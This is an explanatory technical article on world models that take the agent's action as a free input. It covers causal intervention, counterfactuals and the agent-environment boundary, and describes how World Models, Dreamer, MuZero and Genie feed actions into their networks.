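# World models that take the agent's action as a free input

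## What does it mean for a world model to take the action as a free input?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment. The prediction may be the next camera image, the next reward, or an internal state that stands in for them. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards. The term now covers video generators, robot simulators and much else, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

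Many of these models nonetheless predict what happens next from the situation so far and an action that comes from outside the model. The 2018 system World Models, the reinforcement-learning agent Dreamer, the game-playing program MuZero and the playable-video generator Genie all work this way. None of them represents the process that chooses the action as part of the world.

### The loop, and a family of distributions

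A delivery robot reaches a junction in a warehouse, and its camera shows two aisles. Its policy, the rule or network that chooses an action from what the robot has observed, outputs "left". The motors turn while the people and forklifts in the warehouse continue their own work. A moment later, the camera adds a new image to the record that the policy will use to choose the next action. This cycle is called the agent-environment loop. The usual formalism for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a hidden state s, the action a helps determine the next state through a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives only a partial observation of the result. For example, the state includes a forklift behind a shelf, even though the robot's camera can't see it.

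Write h for the history, meaning all observations and actions up to now, and o′ for the next observation. A world model that takes actions as input is then a family of distributions

p(o′ | h, a), one for each action a.

For the robot there are two. Under "left" the model might give a 90 per cent chance of a clear aisle and a 10 per cent chance of a blocked one; under "right", 60 and 40. Each pair adds up to one, but no rule ties the pairs to each other, and no entry anywhere gives the chance that the robot will turn left. To predict what the camera will actually show, one has to bring in the policy π and average:

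p(o′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) p(o′ | h, a).

If the policy turns left three times in four, the chance of a clear aisle is 82.5 per cent. The world model contains only the last factor in that sum. Something else has to supply the action, and the model works the same way whether the source is a trained policy, a search procedure, a person at a keyboard or a random number generator. A free action input (engineers also say "exogenous input") is an action supplied from outside the model, whose causes the model does not represent. Feeding in one action after another, and adding each predicted observation to the history, produces a rollout.

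*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) calls this half of the loop the environment channel, which predicts observations from actions. The paper distinguishes it from the agent channel, which predicts actions from observations, and from the joint process, which has no outside input. A network that takes the action as an input may not learn to use it. If the behaviour policy, which produced the training data, took few different actions in a given situation, the network can fit the data by ignoring the action and learning the average p(o′ | h). *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this failure as degenerating into behaviour prediction.

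Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) write in *Shaking the foundations* that in control and reinforcement learning, the agent never enters the probabilistic model, and actions are not random variables but "indexes over families of distributions". A random variable has a probability of its own and can serve as evidence about other things, whereas an index only picks out an entry. For example, looking up April in a table of monthly rainfall gives no information about today's date. The notation p(o′ | h, a) is the same whether a is a random variable or an index, and practitioners speak of "conditioning" on an action when, strictly, they are choosing one distribution from a family.

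### Conditioning and intervention

Judea Pearl's work on causality provides terms for describing what it means to take the action as a free input. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes seeing, written P(y | x), from doing, written P(y | do(x)).

Seeing a stranger carry an umbrella is evidence of rain.
Handing the stranger an umbrella is not.

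Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it rains on 30 per cent of days, and that people carry umbrellas on 80 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Seeing someone with an umbrella then raises the probability of rain to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent. If a shop instead hands an umbrella to everyone who walks past, the probability of rain given an umbrella stays at 30 per cent, because having an umbrella no longer depends on the weather.

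Conditioning on an action means updating beliefs after seeing it, including beliefs about what caused it. An intervention sets the action regardless of its usual causes, so the action gives no evidence about them. In a causal model, do(a) replaces the rule that normally produces the action with the chosen value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl defines confounding as the presence of unobserved causes of two or more variables. Rain is a confounder in data that record umbrellas and shoes but not the weather, because it leads people to carry umbrellas and also wets their shoes. Umbrella carriers in such data would have wetter shoes, and someone who mistook this for an effect of umbrellas would stop handing them out.

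Ortega and colleagues show where the difference enters the arithmetic. Let θ be some hidden fact, such as which aisle the forklift is in, and let o be what the agent observes after acting. Treating the action as evidence gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

while treating it as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ), which measures how strongly the action indicates its causes, is gone. A model in which actions are indexes never has this factor. An agent that picks its own action at a junction learns nothing about the forklift from the choice itself, only from what the camera shows afterwards. The standard world model is right on this point, and a predictor that treats its own outputs as evidence is making a mistake. Ortega and colleagues make this case with a puzzle about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

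*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) explains that a model that takes actions as input is meant to answer P(Y | H, do(A = a)), the probability of outcome Y given history H if something outside sets the action to a, but learns the ordinary conditional p(Y | H, A) from logged data. These can differ. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) derives conditions under which they agree, mainly that the recorded history contains everything the behaviour policy used to choose its actions, and that the policy sometimes took the action in question.

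Yang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the outcome from hidden influences on the action, which people often confuse. If neither the camera nor the policy could detect a forklift, the outcome is uncertain, but the equality still holds because the forklift didn't influence the choice of action. The equality can fail if a human driver steered the robot during data collection, heard the forklift and turned away from it, and the log recorded the turn but not the sound.

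### Two senses of "counterfactual"

Writers on world models use the word "counterfactual" for questions about both the future and the past, and "What if the robot went right?" can be either. Baltieri and colleagues apply the word to any course of action that the agent could feed to the environment but in practice does not. Pearl uses it only for questions like "What if I had acted differently?", where the actual action and its outcome are already known. He classifies "What if I do X?" as a question about doing.

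Most rollouts predict what would happen if the agent took a given action now. The model starts from the history up to the present, takes "right" as the action, and samples new chance events along the way, such as whether a person steps out or a pallet falls. This is only an intervention. A strict counterfactual is about a particular past episode. For example, if the robot went left yesterday, met a stalled truck and arrived late, the counterfactual question is whether it would have been on time had it gone right, with the same trucks and people about.

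We can pose that question formally by writing each transition as a fixed function of state, action and chance, s′ = f(s, a, u), and treating u as a fact about the past that the record partly reveals. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) builds counterfactually guided policy search on this idea. The method infers the chance events behind a logged episode, holds them fixed, and replays the episode with actions from another policy. In a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban where each tile had a 90 per cent chance of appearing empty, policies trained on such replays beat policies trained on layouts that a model generated from scratch, many of which had no solution. The researchers supplied the true rules of the puzzle, so the model only had to learn which starting layouts were likely.

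Knowing the distribution of outcomes under each action is not enough to answer the strict question of whether a different action would have changed the outcome in the same situation. Suppose each aisle gets the robot to its shelf on time on half of all trips. In one warehouse, the same shift change clogs both aisles at once, so switching would never have saved a late trip. In another, traffic fills one aisle exactly when it leaves the other, so switching would always have saved a late trip. Both warehouses give the same pair of distributions. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that logged data determine the distribution of outcomes under each action, and therefore the average gain from switching, but not how often switching would have helped or harmed in the same situation.

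*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) attempts the strict version anyway. It likens an ordinary world model to a program that generates pictures and a counterfactual one to a program that edits them. One test uses the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which a runner jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. Given a recorded moment in which the dinosaur stood still, an ordinary model that receives "jump" generates new obstacles along with the jump, while the counterfactual model keeps the recorded obstacles and changes the dinosaur. The error in reproducing the obstacles was 9.57 for the ordinary model and 2.34 for the counterfactual one. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles, against 7.9 per cent for those trained with the ordinary one, though results for the ordinary model varied a great deal between training runs.

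Kim and colleagues made this counterfactual model from an ordinary one by running its image generator backwards to recover the random noise that would have produced the recorded frame, then running it forwards from that noise with a different action. The noise doesn't need to be recovered when a model generated the original episode. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) branches a generated video by keeping the same opening frames and noise and changing only the actions.

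Such replays need careful interpretation because more than one function f fits the same transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that any of these functions works for their learning method. But someone who wants to know whether yesterday's robot would really have been on time needs the right f, and the logs alone don't determine which one that is, as the example of the two warehouses shows.

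### The Cartesian boundary

Each formula so far relies on a boundary between the agent and its environment, with actions passing from the agent to the environment and observations passing back. This is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that the environment can only send the agent sensory information in a set format, so nothing in the environment can kill the agent or alter how it thinks. A psychedelic mushroom breaks the boundary by altering how the agent thinks, and an anvil that the agent drops on its own head breaks it by killing the agent.

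*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the boundary with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, and if she is certain that she will not turn right, the conditional probability of anything given "right" is zero divided by zero. Alexei doesn't have this problem because his button press is an input to the function and needs no probability.

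AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is the purest example of an agent like Alexei. It weighs every computable environment, each of which is a program that takes a string of actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI is not computable, so none of these environments contains it.

A learned world model with a free action input also separates the agent from its environment, usually without anyone having decided that it should. The agent affects the prediction only through the action a. If a forklift crushes the robot's on-board computer, a good world model may well predict a black image, but it will still accept "left" as the next action, even though the computer that chose the robot's actions has been destroyed.

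Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, turn the boundary into a definition. They have in mind an operator who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, and they start from the old thought experiment of a brain in a vat, where a computer reads the brain's outgoing signals and feeds it plausible sensations in return. An ideal vat, they argue, depends on three things only: the actions the agent can take, the outcomes that can reach it, and the statistical relation between the two. They call that relation an interface and define it as the collection of distributions

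p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, a₂, …) for every time t,

where y is an outcome, which may bundle an observation with a reward. Each complete sequence of actions gets its own random process over outcomes. An interface is anticipation-free if the outcomes up to time t depend only on the actions up to time t. The definition makes no reference to the agent's "computational capabilities, architecture, or internal functioning".

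Rosas and colleagues distinguish a world model from the interface, defining it as a process of hidden states that could generate the interface. One of their two requirements is that, given the history before time t, the actions from t onwards carry no information about the world's states up to t. They present this as a guarantee of time's arrow, meaning that later actions cannot affect earlier states. The requirement also rules out inferring the world's state from an action, as one infers rain from an umbrella. If a driver steers by a sound that the log omits, the driver's actions do carry information about the present state, so records of that driving, treated as plain statistics, violate the requirement.

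The definition deliberately leaves the agent out. The operator can put any agent in the vat, however capable, and can drop from the simulation anything that makes no difference at the interface. For example, a test world for a simple robot doesn't have to include the quantum dynamics of the planet. But the definition also can't represent facts about the agent, such as that it is cautious or that a copy of it is driving the robot in the next aisle. This raises the questions of what a free action input makes possible and what it leaves out.

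## How do World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie feed actions into the model?

The formula p(o′ | h, a) leaves most design choices open. The history h grows without limit, so a network needs a fixed-size summary of it. The next observation o′ may be an image with thousands of pixels, most of which don't matter, so the designer has to decide what the network should predict instead. The designer also has to decide where the action a enters the calculation. These choices differ across World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie, and so does the location of the policy. In MuZero, the same trained network models the world and predicts the agent's own choices, but it still accepts any action as input.

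### Forward models before 2018

Networks that predict the next state from a state and an action are older than the current sense of "world model". Engineers called them forward models. In 1989 Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one to predict how a trailer truck moves when it reverses at a given steering angle. They then used it to train a second network, the controller, to back the truck up to a loading dock. The forward model took the controller's steering angle as input, with no record of how the controller chose it.

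*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) traces its system to Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Making the World Differentiable*. The forward model in that paper was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. In Sutton's Dyna, from the same period, the agent uses every real step to improve both its policy and its model. Between real steps, it picks a situation it has visited and an action it has tried there, feeds both to the model, and learns from the predicted reward and next state as if they were real.

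Many of these systems worked with a few measured quantities, such as angles and speeds. PILCO, a 2011 method, learned to swing up a pendulum and ride a unicycle. It modelled the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that needs too much computation for long histories of images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with the first version that worked at scale from raw pixels.

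### World Models

Ha and Schmidhuber divided their agent into vision, memory and a controller, which they label V, M and C. V is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to do so by rebuilding the image from them. In a car-racing game seen from above, this list, written z, has 32 entries. M is a recurrent network with a memory vector hₜ, which stands in for the history h of the general formula. It predicts the next compressed image:

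P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ).

At each step, M receives the compressed image and the action together, updates its memory, and outputs a mixture of Gaussians (a weighted sum of bell curves). A mixture can assign probability to two quite different futures, such as one where a monster shoots and one where it doesn't, without assigning much to their blurred average.

The controller C is a single linear layer:

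aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b.

The controller takes 32 numbers from V and 256 from M, and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. It therefore has 3 × 288 weights and 3 offsets, or 867 parameters, compared with about 420,000 in M and 4.3 million in V. Ha and Schmidhuber kept it this small so that they could train it with an evolutionary method, which tries many settings of the weights and generates new ones around those that score best. M has no access to the controller's weights or offsets. In the online version of the paper, readers can override the controller's action, and M keeps generating the road without adjustment.

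World Models trained V and M on 10,000 recorded runs in which the car acted at random. Random actions rule out confounding because they don't depend on anything in the game. But random driving reaches only part of what a skilled driver would see.

In the car-racing experiment, M's only role was to give C a memory vector as an extra input. M predicted no rewards, and C learned in the real game. With V alone, the agent averaged 632 points over 100 trials, with a spread of 251. Adding M's memory raised the average to 906, above the 900 needed to solve the game, and reduced the spread to 21. Feeding actions into M mattered here only because it kept the memory up to date.

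The second experiment relied on the free action input much more heavily. It used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them for as long as it can. M now also predicted d, a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent dies:

P(zₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ).

M can therefore replace the game. The program draws the next z from M, passes it to the controller, feeds the controller's action back into M, and repeats until M predicts a death. M had learned from recordings alone that "left" moves the agent left and that walls stop it. The best controller trained entirely in this generated game survived an average of 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counts as solving it. The generated game was harder because World Models added randomness to it, partly to stop controllers from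 exploiting M's errors.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between collecting data with the current controller and retraining M. In this version M would model

P(xₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, hₜ),

where x is the observation and r the reward. The next action is now among the things to predict. Their reasoning was that M could absorb a skill such as walking from C, which would leave C free to learn where to walk. The present action aₜ is still an input, so the proposal combines a free action input with a prediction of what the agent will do one step later. The two games were simple enough to solve without it.

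### Dreamer

In World Models, the researchers trained the parts one after another. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, the third version of an agent that trains all its parts at once on its own growing store of experience. Its parts are a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates future reward.

The world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its state has a deterministic part h, which is the memory, and a random part z, which is a code for the current observation. With ∼ meaning "drawn from", the equations are

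hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) for the memory,

zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) for the encoder, which sees the image xₜ,

ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) for the dynamics predictor, which doesn't, and

r̂ₜ, ĉₜ, x̂ₜ ∼ p(· | hₜ, zₜ) for separate predictors of the reward, the continuation flag and the image.

The continuation flag c is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends, for example because the agent has died.

Suppose the warehouse robot has just turned left. The function f updates the memory using the action "left" and the previous code. The dynamics predictor then uses only the memory to predict a distribution over codes, some of which might represent a clear aisle and others a blocked one. When the camera image arrives, the encoder uses it to produce the actual code. A rollout has no camera image, so the model samples ẑₜ from the dynamics predictor's distribution and continues from that code. The action appears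 only in the equation for f, so it can affect the predicted reward or image only by changing the memory.

The random part lets the model represent several possible outcomes of the same action, while the deterministic part carries information across many steps without the noise of repeated sampling. In one demonstration, the model received five images from a maze and all the actions that followed, and it predicted the next 45 frames without seeing another image.

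The training loss for the world model is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep,

with

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ),

L_dyn = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]).

L_pred is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual image, reward and flag. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. L_dyn uses it to push the predictor's guess towards the code the encoder produces after seeing the image. L_rep uses the same formula but adjusts the encoder to make the codes easier to predict. The floor of 1 switches both terms off once the two distributions are close. Without it, the encoder could make prediction trivial by leaving most of the information out of the codes.

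None of these terms has the form −ln p(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ), so the loss doesn't penalise the world model for failing to predict the agent's actions, even though the stored experience includes all of them.

The actor and critic read the model's state sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ). To train them, Dreamer takes states from real experience and starts a rollout from each. The actor draws an action from π(aₜ | sₜ), the world model computes the next state along with its reward and continuation flag, and the cycle repeats over a horizon of 16 steps. The estimated return, meaning the total of present and later rewards, is

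Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁),

where vₜ is the critic's estimate, γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards slightly, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout instead of to the critic. A continuation flag of zero cancels everything after it, so death enters the calculation as the end of all reward. Training makes an action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short, with a small bonus for keeping the choices varied.

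The critic estimates returns under the current actor, so its estimates go out of date whenever the actor changes. The world model's equations don't include the actor, so they don't need revising when it changes, though a new actor may reach situations on which the model has had little training. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples actions directly from the actor without looking ahead, so it tries out hypothetical actions only during training. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

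Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play, practising only inside its world model. The policy is part of the same transformer as the world model. It reads the model's representations of images and actions, but the researchers blocked information from flowing the other way. The agent's current task can therefore influence the predicted images only through the policy's actions.

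### MuZero

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, doesn't try to predict observations at all. It has a representation function h (here a function, not a memory), a dynamics function g and a prediction function f:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ),

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ),

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The index k counts hypothetical steps from the present. The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state s⁰. The function g takes an internal state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and a new internal state. The function f takes an internal state and returns p, a probability for each possible next action, and v, the expected return. The internal state is trained only to help predict rewards, values and action probabilities. It doesn't have to match a chess position or a screen, or contain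 enough information to redraw one.

MuZero chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. The root of the tree is s⁰, and each branch is an action. Each simulation moves down from the root, preferring actions that have a high estimated value, a high probability under f, or few visits so far. When it reaches an action that the search hasn't tried from that state, g computes the resulting state and reward, and f gives that state a value and a new set of probabilities. The search then uses the value to update the estimates along the path back to the root. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks its real move from the search policy, which gives each action a probability that grows with the number of visits it received at the root.

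In a board game, the opponent's moves are also inputs to the dynamics function g. This function doesn't model how either player chooses moves, so the search has to supply them for both sides.

To train the network, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of recorded play, compute s⁰ from the observations at its start, and feed the actions that really followed into g for K = 5 steps. At every step they compare the three predictions with the record:

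loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(observed reward, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(return, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(search policy, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖².

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, each ℓ measures an error, and the last term discourages large parameters θ. In board games, the target for v is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The target for p is the search policy MuZero computed when it reached that point.

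The targets for p and v therefore both depend on the agent. The target for p is how MuZero itself chose after searching, and the target for v is affected by how well MuZero plays from a given position. Training adjusts all three functions together, so errors in p and v also change g and h, and the internal state comes to hold information that helps to predict the agent's choices. MuZero still performed well in Atari games when its search was cut to a single simulation, so that moves came from p alone, which is evidence that this information is substantial. The researchers suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

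The action fed to g is still free. Suppose a MuZero-style program controls the warehouse robot, and f gives "left" a probability of 95 per cent and "right" 5 per cent. The search is less likely to try "right", but if it does, g computes the new state and reward in the same way as it would for "left", because the probability isn't an input to g. The agent's habits do affect the value that f then assigns to the new state. That value estimates what happens if the robot turns right once and afterwards chooses as it usually does. Deeper search replaces this estimate with a better one.

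MuZero takes actions as input and predicts the policy, but two earlier systems didn't do both. The predictron predicted values with no action input, which amounts to averaging over whatever the policy does. Value prediction networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero, took actions as input but didn't predict the policy.

MuZero's dynamics function g is deterministic. It returns one next state for each action, so it can't represent chance as Dreamer's random codes can. This suits chess, and the researchers left random transitions for later work. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had been given the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers.

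### Genie

World Models, DreamerV3 and MuZero all learn from recordings that include the actions, but most video on the internet has no record of which buttons someone pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) trained a playable world model on 30,000 hours of such video, taken from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games. Its network infers the actions from the video as codes called latent actions.

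The latent action model, which infers them, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes all the frames up to time t and the next frame, xₜ₊₁, and outputs a code ãₜ. The decoder takes the earlier frames and the codes, and is trained to reconstruct xₜ₊₁. There are only eight possible codes, so each carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe an image. Because the decoder can predict much of the next frame from the earlier ones, training pushes the encoder to use its three bits for the most important changes that the earlier frames don't determine. For instance, if a character stands at the edge of a gap, the code might distinguish a jump from a step back.

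A tokenizer, which Bruce and colleagues train beforehand, compresses each frame into discrete tokens z. A transformer then learns the dynamics,

p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, ã₁, …, ãₜ₋₁),

by filling in the tokens of the next frame. Earlier designs often attached the action to the frame as an extra input. Bruce and colleagues found that users had better control when the network instead added a vector for the action to its internal representation of the frame. The full system has 10.7 billion parameters, of which 10.1 billion are in the dynamics model.

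To play, a person supplies a starting image, such as a photograph or sketch, and picks a whole number from 0 to 7. The program looks up the corresponding code, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the person picks again. Play uses only the latent action model's table of eight codes, not its encoder or decoder. A new player can't tell what each number does, but its meaning stays consistent across images, and Bruce and colleagues compare working it out to "learning the buttons on a new controller". Feeding in the codes inferred from an existing video recreates that video, and changing them produces a different one.

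During training, the encoder computes the code from the next frame, so the code is direct evidence about the outcome. During play, the player sets the code before the next frame exists. This second case exactly fits Ortega and colleagues' description of actions as indexes, since the player's number is an index into a table. The difference between training and play is harmless if the codes capture only what the player controlled. But the loss doesn't separate a button press from a camera movement or an enemy's jump, and a code that mixes them misrepresents what a button does. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) therefore describes the code as an abstract factor in how the scene develops, not as a physical action.

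Bruce and colleagues also measured whether the model uses its codes. They generated each video once with the inferred codes and once with random ones, and compared how closely the fourth frame of each version matched the original. A model that ignored its action input, the failure that *AnyGoal* warns of, would score zero.

During play, the person or program that picks the codes acts as the policy. Other researchers have used latent actions to train policies directly. *VideoWorld* (2025) explains that LAPO uses one network to infer an action from successive frames and a second to check it by predicting the later frame. LAPA uses discrete latent actions to pretrain robot-control models before they see any labelled actions.

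### Genie 4

Later versions of Genie replaced the eight numbers with ordinary controls. According to Google DeepMind (2024), a person or an agent gives Genie 2 a keyboard and mouse action at each step, and the model simulates the next observation. In a scene with a robot, the model has to infer from the image that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees or clouds. Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie* lists W, A, S and D for moving, the space bar for jumping and the arrow keys for turning the camera.

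Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Developers got access a day later, and *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) describes 720p worlds with real-time controls.

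Users can also change a Genie 4 world by typing while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page lists adding characters, moving the camera and changing the weather. This stretches the meaning of "action", because a key press makes a character do something it can do, but a typed command to make it snow intervenes on the environment from outside, in a way no character in the scene could.

Genie 4 also works with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Gangwar describes as a guiding agent. Gemini breaks a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. It therefore acts as a policy outside the video model, choosing what to do next from what it has observed. Genie 4 itself predicts the behaviour of the people in the scene, who talk and react to events.

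These descriptions cover what a user can do but don't include the equations. Genie 4 clearly takes input from outside, but the exact form of that input is known only for the 2024 system, which uses a latent code. The descriptions don't specify whether a key press still enters the network as a latent code or as a labelled action, or whether typed commands enter the same way. They also don't specify which recordings Google used for training or whether those recordings had action labels.

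### Text in place of images

The same arrangement works when the observations are text. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps a software agent use websites. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking a particular button. For each one, a language model receives the current page and the proposed action, and describes what the page would show afterwards. WebDreamer then scores the descriptions, and the agent carries out the best action. One language model can do all of these jobs under different prompts, acting as both policy and world model. Because the action is part of the prompt, the model can still predict the result of an action it didn't choose.

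The table compares the four main designs.

| Design | Actions in the training data | Where the action enters | What the network predicts | Where the policy sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models (2018) | Random | Recurrent network M, together with the compressed image | Next compressed image; in VizDoom also death | Small separate controller |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | The agent's own past actions | Memory update f | Next code, reward, continuation, image | Separate actor that reads the model's state |
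| MuZero (2019) | The agent's own past actions | Dynamics function g | Reward, value, search policy | Tree search, guided by predictions from f |
| Genie (2024) | Eight codes inferred from video | Dynamics transformer, added to the frame's representation | Tokens of the next frame | Outside the system, with the person or program that picks the codes |

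## Why is it cheap to ask what another action would do?

The warehouse robot's policy nearly always turns left at the junction, and an engineer wants to know what the robot would encounter if it turned right. Because the world model takes the action as a free input, the engineer can replace "left" with "right" and run the model again, which takes one more pass through the network. Another way is to alter the policy until it outputs "right", but the engineer then has to decide what to alter, such as the policy's weights, its goal or the camera image it receives, and any of these changes could also affect its later choices.

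Predicting what another action would do takes little work for four reasons. The model doesn't have to reproduce the process that chooses the action, and the same model works with any policy. It can run many rollouts at once in small internal states. It also returns a prediction for every action, including those the agent will never take. Using small internal states is a separate design choice from the free action input, and some later systems have given up part of the benefit of small states.

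### Leaving out the process that chooses

The more complicated the process that chooses actions, the more computation a world model saves by leaving it out. The small controller in World Models needs almost no computation, but MuZero runs up to 800 simulations to choose each real move. A model that reproduced this choice at every imagined step would have to run searches inside searches without end. MuZero avoids this because its search can feed any action straight into the dynamics function. When a person plays in a Genie world, nobody has a program that could reproduce how the player chooses.

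Because the action is a free input, researchers don't have to build a new model for each new policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4's Minecraft policy inside its world model and also let a person play in that model with a mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model.

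The model also learned what actions do from relatively little video with recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, varying how many of those hours included the player's actions. They scored each version on a scale from 0 (no recorded actions) to 100 (all of them). With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85 and 100 on two measures of image accuracy. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75. Most of what the model learned about Minecraft therefore came from video without recorded actions.

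A world model can still become less accurate when the policy changes. *World-VLA-Loop*, a method for improving robot policies inside a world model, further trains the model on the updated policy's rollouts. The reason, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

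### Rollouts in compact states

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original Dreamer, which received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. The random part of its internal state had 30 numbers. A rollout needs only these states and their accompanying memory, so the model could compute thousands of rollouts in parallel without generating any images. Each rollout ran for 15 steps, and a learned value estimate accounted for all later rewards.

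The first Dreamer also used the model to tell the actor how to improve. An agent in the real world observes the reward for the action it took, but not how the reward would have changed if it had steered slightly further left. Inside the model, the reward is a smooth function of the next state s′, which is a smooth function of the action a, which depends on the actor's parameters φ. For a single step, the chain rule gives

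∂r/∂φ = (∂r/∂s′)(∂s′/∂a)(∂a/∂φ).

The middle factor measures how the next state responds to a small change in the action. A model can provide it only if the action is an input that we can vary while holding everything else fixed. Dreamer's actions were partly random, so Hafner and colleagues wrote each one as a = tanh(μ + σε), where the actor outputs μ and σ and the noise ε comes from outside the actor. With the noise fixed, the action is a smooth function of μ and σ. One backward pass through a 15-step rollout then computes how to adjust every parameter, without trying other actions.

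On 20 simulated control tasks, this Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps in the environment. D4PG, the strongest agent without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet, an earlier agent with the same world model but no actor, planned each action from scratch and averaged 332 after 5 million steps. It also took 11 hours of computing per million steps, compared with about 3 for Dreamer.

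The Dreamer series kept its compact states but later stopped training the actor by passing gradients through the model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, which ran 2,500 rollouts of 15 steps in parallel on one graphics processor. Reinforce, a simpler method, worked much better than passing gradients through the model in Atari games, while the reverse was true for continuous control. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce to train its actor on every task, comparing each return with the critic's estimate. This doesn't require calculating how the return would respond to a small change in the action. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 did better on a set of 3D mazes and puzzles after 100 million frames than two earlier agents did after a billion. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's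 estimate.

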